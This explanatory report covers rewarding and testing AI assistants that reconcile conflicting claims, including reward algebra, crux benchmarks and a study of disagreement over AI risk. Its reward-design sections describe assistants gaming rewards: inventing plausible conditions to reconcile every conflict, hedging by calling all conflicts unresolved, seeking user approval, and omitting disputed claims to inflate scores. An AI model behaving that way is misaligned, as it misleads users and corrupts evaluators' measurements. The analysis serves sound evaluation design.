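Chan and colleagues gave no positive reward for an explanation that was merely compatible with the premise, because avoiding a contradiction is the easier part of the task. They chose reinforcement learning over imitating model answers partly because a pair can have several good explanations.

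The training method, DAPO, compares each explanation's reward with the average for its group of eight. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that pair. If the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1, the average is about −0.06, so training makes even the explanations that scored 0 slightly more likely.

DAPO also limits how much one update can change the model. If a word starts with a probability of 1 per cent, a limit of 0.20 means the update stops pushing that probability up once it passes 1.2 per cent. A limit of 0.36 raises the cutoff to 1.36 per cent. A higher limit is meant to keep the model trying unusual explanations instead of settling on a few. Chan and colleagues trained three models at each of three limits and gave them two tests that required no reconciliation, using True Detective's 191 detective puzzles and 250 murder mysteries from MuSR.

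| Qwen3.5-2B | True Detective | MuSR |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 22.5% | 38.4% |
| Trained, limit 0.20 | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| Trained, limit 0.28 | 24.6% | 40.5% |
| Trained, limit 0.36 | 23.7% | 43.2% |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 25.7% | 57.2% |

The trained models answered without reasoning first. On MuSR, the best setting gained about 5 percentage points, roughly a quarter of what the untrained model gained by reasoning first. On True Detective, training added between one and four correct answers out of 191. The middle limit did best on one test and worst on the other, so the differences between limits may well be noise.

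The gain on MuSR is also hard to interpret. Each murder mystery has two suspects, so guessing would be right about half the time. Even after training, the models scored below that. They may have improved partly by giving a usable answer more often.

Even a large gain on these tests would be weak evidence of how well a model handles factual disputes. A detective story has one culprit, so the model has to pick one answer, whereas reconciling two claims means showing how both can be true. Chan and colleagues call the run a proof of concept. They don't report whether the trained models became better at reconciling sentences, or more likely to explain away substantive conflicts.

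The reward is a reason to worry about that second possibility. If the model wrote that the hypothesis was simply wrong, the premise and explanation together would contradict the hypothesis, and the reward would be −1. An irrelevant remark that left the hypothesis open would get 0, and an invented condition that fitted would get at least 0.5. The reward therefore penalises the model for recognising a real conflict. This matters little if every pair is reconcilable, but an assistant for factual disputes will meet many pairs that can't be reconciled.

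The full reward of 1 also suits hidden conditions badly. It requires p to make e likely, and p and e together to make h likely. But

P(h | p) ≥ P(e | p) × P(h | p, e).

If both probabilities on the right are above 0.71, their product is above 0.5, so h is more likely true than false given p alone. The judge would then have been wrong to call p and h contradictory. So an explanation will earn the full reward mostly when the judge misread the original pair or labels it inconsistently. A scope condition usually adds information that neither claim contains, such as when someone took a reading, and would get a reward of only 0.5. A developer adapting this reward for factual disputes should drop the bonus and instead check whether the condition is true.

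### A penalty for false reconciliation

Suppose a developer gives an assistant a reward of 1 for a correct reconciliation, −c for a false one and 0 for reporting that the conflict is unresolved. If the assistant's reconciliation has probability q of being correct, its expected reward is

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c.

This is above 0 only if

q > c/(1 + c).

With a penalty of c = 1, the assistant should reconcile two claims only when it is more than 50 per cent sure of being right. The threshold rises to 75 per cent with c = 3 and 90 per cent with c = 9. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so the assistant should attempt a reconciliation whenever it has any chance of being right.

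Suppose the assistant handles 100 disputes. Its best guess at the hidden condition has a 90 per cent chance of being right in 40 of them, a 50 per cent chance in 30 and a 10 per cent chance in the other 30.

| Disputes that the assistant reconciles | Correct | False | Reward with c = 0 | Reward with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 54 | 46 | 54 | −84 |
| The 70 with at least a 50% chance | 51 | 19 | 51 | −6 |
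| The 40 with a 90% chance | 36 | 4 | 36 | 24 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the assistant gets the highest reward by reconciling every dispute. The 30 least promising disputes add 3 to its reward but produce 27 false reconciliations. With c = 3, it gets the highest reward by reconciling only the 40 disputes it is fairly sure about.

The penalty helps only if the assistant can tell strong cases from weak ones. If all 100 disputes looked alike to it, each reconciliation would have a 54 per cent chance of being right. With a penalty of c = 3, it would then learn to call every conflict unresolved, which is another form of hedging. A developer could start with a penalty of about 1 and raise it as the assistant gets better at judging its own proposals.

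The mix of examples also affects how large c needs to be. The unreviewed collection that Zhang and colleagues drew from had five apparent conflicts for every substantive one. Suppose an assistant always found the right condition for an apparent conflict but couldn't tell the two kinds apart. If it reconciled everything, it would be right five times in six, and it would gain by doing so unless c was above 5. With equal numbers of each kind, that threshold would fall to 1.

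A reward of 0 for every unresolved conflict also gives the assistant no reason to say which side the evidence favours. The developer could fix this by giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −c for a wrong one. A conflict can't be both only apparent and substantive, so the probability that a reconciliation is right and the probability that a verdict is right add up to at most 1. If c is at least 1, they can't both be above the threshold. The assistant would then reconcile the claims if the first probability is above the threshold, choose a side if the second is, and otherwise report that the conflict is unresolved.

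All this assumes that the grader knows the right answer. Suppose the grader passes a correct reconciliation with probability t and a false one with probability f. The assistant then gains by reconciling when

qt + (1 − q)f > c/(1 + c).

A strict grader can make the assistant too cautious. Chan and colleagues' judge passed about 71 per cent of the explanations that both human checkers accepted and 15 per cent of those that both rejected. With c = 3, even a reconciliation that was certain to be correct would have only a 71 per cent chance of passing, below the 75 per cent it needs, so the assistant would learn never to attempt one.

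The opposite happens if the grader checks only whether a condition would explain the findings, not whether it is real. Such a grader might pass, say, 80 per cent of conditions, whether true or invented. The chance of passing then doesn't depend on q, so with c = 3 the assistant would again learn to reconcile everything. A larger penalty wouldn't help. With c = 9 the threshold is 90 per cent, and the assistant would reject true conditions along with invented ones. The grader needs evidence about whether the condition is real, such as results from studies that the assistant hasn't seen.

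User ratings have the same weakness, because people usually can't tell a true condition from an invented one, and both sides may like to hear that they are right. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model that optimises for immediate approval fails where people need it most.

### When to ask before answering

The same rewards affect whether an assistant asks what people meant. Let m be the chance that its reply is right without asking, m′ the chance after asking, and k the cost of delaying and bothering the user. Asking raises the expected reward by

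(1 + c)(m′ − m) − k.

Suppose a question would raise the chance of a correct answer from 70 to 95 per cent, and asking it reduces the reward by k = 0.3. With no penalty for wrong answers, asking changes the expected reward by 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the assistant would learn to guess. With a penalty of c = 3, asking raises the expected reward by 4 × 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.7. The expected reward after asking is then 4 × 0.95 − 3 − 0.3 = 0.5, so asking is also better than calling the conflict unresolved. A penalty for wrong answers can therefore teach an assistant to ask more questions without a separate reward for each one. A fixed reward for every question would encourage it to ask even when it already knew enough.

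Cattan and colleagues left clarifying questions out of their expected replies because they wanted one approach for every type of conflict, so an assistant trained on those replies would never learn to ask. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that even a small model can learn to, since training nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's score for finding planted disagreements. But the model's questions are about what people assume, not whether the evidence supports them. If the man and his sister both turn out to mean resting blood pressure, the assistant still has to tell them who is right.

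## Measuring the skill

No existing measure covers everything a good assistant does to reconcile claims. When a man and his sister disagree about exercise and blood pressure, a good assistant recognises whether the conflict is only apparent. If it is, the assistant states what each of them meant, names a real condition that explains the difference, and leaves them with less to disagree about. If they disagree about the same readings, it tells them so. The closest measures score how informative a question is, whether a model can predict what its own conclusions depend on, and how much of a disagreement one question explains.

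### How much a question tells you

The value of information of a question is how much you should expect its answer to reduce your uncertainty about something else. Entropy measures that uncertainty. If you give a claim probability x, its entropy in bits is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x),

which is 1 when x is 0.5 and 0 when you are certain either way.

Let p be your probability for the claim now. You think the answer to some other question will be yes with probability q. A yes would move you to p₁ and a no to p₀. The value of information is then

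VOI = H(p) − [qH(p₁) + (1 − q)H(p₀)].

Suppose you think a drug has a 0.5 probability of working. A trial is equally likely to succeed or fail, and would raise your probability to 0.7 if it succeeded and lower it to 0.3 if it failed. H(0.5) is 1 bit, and H(0.7) and H(0.3) are both 0.881 bits, so the trial would reduce your uncertainty by 0.119 bits. The reduction would be 1 bit if the trial were sure to settle the question, and zero if you would stay at 0.5 whatever the result.

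A question scores well only if its answer is uncertain as well as relevant. A question about a discovery that would prove the drug works, but has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, scores about 0.01 bits.

### Questions scored by market prices

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to score questions that models ask. It took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, such as whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by 31 December. Each of eight models read up to ten news articles and proposed one yes-or-no crux that should have an answer within a given 30-day window. Another model then searched the news for the answer and when it became known, and its findings matched human checks 92.6 per cent of the time. The score depends on how far the market price moved between the 24 hours before the answer became known and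 the 24 hours after.

Only one answer ever comes true, so nobody can observe where the price would have gone after the other. Dai and colleagues get round this by averaging over many questions. If p is the market's probability before the answer and p′ its probability afterwards, each crux scores

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

If prices don't drift predictably up or down, the expected score equals the value of information. The fall in entropy, H(p) − H(p′), has the same expected value, but it is negative for some surprises. When a price jumps from 0.2 to 0.5, entropy rises from 0.72 to 1 bit, even though traders have learned something. The formula above scores that jump at 0.32 bits.

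The table shows some of the average scores. Its last column gives the size of the move from 50 per cent that would earn the same score.

| | Average score (bits) | Equivalent move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | to 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | to 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | to 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (lowest of the eight) | 0.009 | to 56% |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 | to 55% |
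| Best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | to 71% |

Prices move all the time, so even a random moment scores above zero. Only the first three of the eight models beat a random moment by a statistically significant margin, even before correcting for the number of models tested. The best model scored about an eighth of the hindsight figure, but nobody could reach that figure because some of the largest price moves were noise or came from unforeseeable events.

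The scores seem to measure something useful. They correlated at 0.90 with a general index of the models' capability. When Dai and colleagues gave three other models the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, along with their answers, those models' average squared error in forecasting the original events fell from 0.198 to 0.176. But the score for any single crux means little, because the price may have moved on other news that day. The test uses past events, so it can't include models trained after them, and all eight models tested are well behind the best models of late 2026.

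Small differences in wording could change a score substantially. On the question about the Louvre jewels, Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, so the second scored 0.002 bits. A test that compared the two texts would rate them as nearly the same, which is another reason not to score proposed conditions by their similarity to a reference answer.

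Dai and colleagues gave zero to any crux too vague to have a clear answer, so that a model couldn't gain by being vague. A test of reconciliations could also give zero to conditions such as "it depends on the context". But most scientific disputes have no betting market, so a tester would usually have to ask experts or the disputants for their probabilities.

### Do models know what their own answers depend on?

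An assistant could offer to name the cruxes of a question before anyone looks at the evidence. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can do this for their own forecasts. They had a model forecast the same event several times, compared the forecasts in pairs, and extracted the factual questions on which each pair disagreed. They also asked a model to predict those questions without seeing the forecasts.

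The events were 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts each, and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with 29 or 30 forecasts each. For each event, the researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each list. A model scored how closely the cruxes matched, and a program grouped cruxes that the same answer would settle. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists.

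That share depends on the size of the groups, because a crux that matches nothing sits in a group of its own and can never count as shared. Reber and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels that recorded which list each crux came from, and measured the overlap again. With 25 cruxes from each list, a group of two would contain one of each after shuffling with probability

(25 × 25)/1,225 ≈ 51%,

where 1,225 is the number of possible pairs.

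| | Actual overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus questions | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The cruxes that models named in advance matched the ones their forecasts differed on less often than a random shuffle would. This happened in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus questions. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model predicted that the forecasts would differ over whether free throws would be decisive, but one thing they actually differed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

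A result below the shuffled figure shows that the two lists are about different things. It doesn't show that a model would do better by guessing at random, because shuffling puts about half of the real cruxes into the "predicted" list, which no one guessing in advance could do.

Vague predictions don't fully explain the gap. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes about the basketball games, the overlap stayed at about 17 per cent, compared with a shuffled figure of 33 per cent. Three open-weight models from other families showed a gap in the same direction.

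The size of the gap is much less certain. The models that made the predictions were mostly small. For Metaculus, the predicting model saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. A second set of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about ten percentage points. One model did all the matching, and the researchers chose its instructions by how well it agreed with another model, not with people. They also counted every crux equally, though failing to predict a disagreement about turnovers in an old game may not matter much. Nobody has repeated the comparison with each crux weighted by its value of information.

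If the result holds for larger models, an assistant should write several answers and compare them to find what its answer depends on. Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast came closer than predicting them, with an overlap of 18.8 per cent against a shuffled figure of 25.1 per cent in the basketball games, but it still missed many. Comparing answers can also miss hidden conditions when every draft makes the same assumption. If every draft takes "blood pressure" to mean resting blood pressure, the drafts won't disagree about when to take the reading, so the comparison won't reveal that condition.

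### How much of a disagreement one question explains

Value of information concerns one person's beliefs, but a dispute involves at least two people. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues measured how much the answer to a question would narrow a disagreement between two people. Their study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, included 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

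The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

The question whose answer would most reduce the groups' disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The table shows how the answer would change the forecasts of one typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael.

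| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thinks a yes is 15 per cent likely and Yael 31.5 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22.2 per cent, so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7.

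On the study's logarithmic scale, the question removes 5.35 per cent of the pair's disagreement. This small gain comes from the likelier answer, no, which would make Yael less worried and hardly affect Blake.

A little algebra shows why it is hard to find a question that does better. Let a and b be two people's probabilities for the main claim, and suppose they agree that the answer to a crux will be yes with probability w. Write a₁ and b₁ for their probabilities after a yes, and a₀ and b₀ for those after a no. If each person's beliefs are consistent, then

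a − b = w(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − w)(a₀ − b₀).

If two people agree about how likely each answer to a question is, the average gap between their views after learning the answer can't be smaller than the present gap. The question may be very informative to both of them without narrowing their dispute. So a question can be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about how likely its answers are.

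Some questions would drive the groups further apart, such as whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned participants would give this a lot of weight, while most of the sceptics would ignore it. For the typical pair, it would increase the expected disagreement by about 10 per cent. Six other questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the United States would require AI systems to be tested before release. An assistant that chose cruxes by how often people argue about them could easily choose one of these.

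### Different time horizons

The two groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. The wider range included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and very low well-being among the people who remained. These are the median forecasts:

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
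| Any of the wider range of harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the wider range of harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Widening the range of harms cut the ratio between the groups from more than 160 to under 5 but increased the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period then reduced the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points. The groups' median forecasts for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450.

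Both groups answered the same question about 2100, and their answers differed by a factor of more than 100. Looking at the next thousand years shows that many sceptics take the danger seriously and that much of the dispute is about how soon it will come. But the longer time span doesn't make the two forecasts for 2100 compatible, so it would be wrong to tell the groups that they are both right, one about this century and the other about the next thousand years.

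The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the ranking of many of the questions could be due to chance. The forecasts are also from 2023, and both groups may think differently now.

### The gap before and after the condition

The answer to a crux changes what people believe, whereas a scope condition can end a dispute without changing anyone's beliefs about the world, because it changes which claim they are judging. The sister may already know that regular training lowers resting blood pressure, and her brother may already know that pressure rises during a run. Hearing that they interpreted the claim differently may be enough to settle their dispute, even though its value of information about either fact is zero because they learn nothing new about blood pressure.

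A test for scope conditions should therefore also measure the gap between the two sides before and after someone states the condition. The table does this for two disputes, using invented probabilities. The first is between the sister and her brother, and the second is between a runner and his doctor. The runner thinks that the rises during each run accumulate.

| Claim | Sister | Brother | Gap | Runner | Doctor | Gap |
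|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise raises blood pressure | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Blood pressure rises during a run | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Months of running raise resting blood pressure | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The first row gives the gap before the condition, and the other two rows give the gaps after it. One way to score the condition is

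share of the gap closed = 1 − (largest gap after)/(gap before).

For the sister and brother, the score is 1 − 0.05/0.80, or about 94 per cent. For the runner and his doctor, it is zero because they still disagree just as strongly about resting blood pressure. Averaging the later gaps would give the second dispute a score of 50 per cent, and an assistant could raise that score further by adding more claims that everyone accepts.

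The assistant could also cheat by leaving out the claim that the two people still dispute. If it told the runner and his doctor only that blood pressure rises during a run, the gap would appear to close completely. So the list has to include whatever each person says they meant, and the tester should ask them before the assistant replies.

The tester should also ask the sister and brother separately, at the start, about the longer claims. If they already agree about those claims, they had no real conflict to begin with. If they agree only after talking to the assistant, the assistant may have given them good evidence, or it may just have been persuasive.

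Some people will change their minds for reasons unrelated to the debate. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously. A comparison group that discusses the same dispute without the condition the assistant proposed would show how much people converge anyway.

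The gap can also close because both people accept a condition that the assistant invented. The tester therefore has to score separately whether the condition is true, using disputes whose answers are known.

### A test that includes real conflicts

A good test would mix apparent conflicts with substantive ones and report the two kinds of error separately. The missed-reconciliation rate is the share of apparent conflicts that the assistant fails to reconcile. The false-reconciliation rate is the share of substantive conflicts that it reconciles. Overall accuracy can be high even when the false-reconciliation rate is seriously high.

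Suppose a test has 80 apparent conflicts and 20 substantive ones. One assistant reconciles every conflict, and we generously assume it finds the right condition whenever one exists. A more careful assistant reconciles 60 of the apparent conflicts and 3 of the substantive ones.

| | Always reconciles | Careful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent conflicts reconciled | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Substantive conflicts reconciled | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
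| Accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Missed-reconciliation rate | 0% | 25% |
| False-reconciliation rate | 100% | 15% |

The assistant that always reconciles scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it never recognises a real conflict. If there were 50 conflicts of each kind and the error rates stayed the same, its accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, while the careful assistant's would rise to 80. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each kind of conflict separately.

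The test also needs enough substantive conflicts. The older BioDivergence test set has only seven, so a model that got them all right could still have a true error rate of up to about 35 per cent. With 200, a measured error rate of 15 per cent would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

A third rate should record how often the assistant names the right condition when it correctly says that a conflict is only apparent. Otherwise the assistant could attribute every disagreement to the patients' ages and still score well. People should check a sample of these grades, because the automated judge for the sentence-reconciliation task passed many explanations that human markers rejected.

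The test should include some disputes that researchers settle only after the assistant's training has ended. In an older dispute, the assistant may remember the answer, as o3 probably did with the hiring experiment in ExAtlas. Studies that researchers have registered but not finished would be a good source. Before the results come out, the assistant would say which condition it thinks explains the conflict, what the new study should find if that explanation is right, and how confident it is. If it gave an 80 per cent chance that older patients would benefit less, its squared error would be 0.04 if they did and 0.64 if they didn't. The Louvre example shows why the prediction has to specify the exact age limit and the size of the difference. Such studies are scarce and slow, so they could supply only a small part of the test.

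Another part of the test should include decoys. The tester would show the assistant two conflicting studies and suggest either the real condition behind the conflict or a plausible invented one. The tester would then measure the difference between the assistant's acceptance rates for real conditions and decoys. An assistant that accepts 90 per cent of the real conditions and 85 per cent of the decoys is hardly checking them.

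The decoys must be as plausible as the real conditions, so star signs, for example, would be too easy to rule out. One check is to show a model the suggested conditions without the studies. If it can still pick out the decoys, they are too obvious. BERT did well on the warrant task largely because it could use cues in the wording to pick the answers, and badly written decoys would allow the same shortcut. Conditions that researchers tested and found not to matter would make more realistic decoys than invented ones, but they work only if the assistant hasn't read about them in training.

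The people who disagree should judge whether the assistant stated their views correctly. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but they judged this by comparing the two groups' lists of arguments. They didn't ask participants during the project whether they felt understood, and some participants volunteered that the other side was misunderstanding them. A tester should ask people directly whether the assistant has understood them. Each person could first write down their own claim, with its time span and population, and then mark where the assistant's version differs. Someone who sees only the assistant's version might accept a more reasonable claim than the one they had been making. The runner, for example, might agree that he had only meant readings taken during a run.
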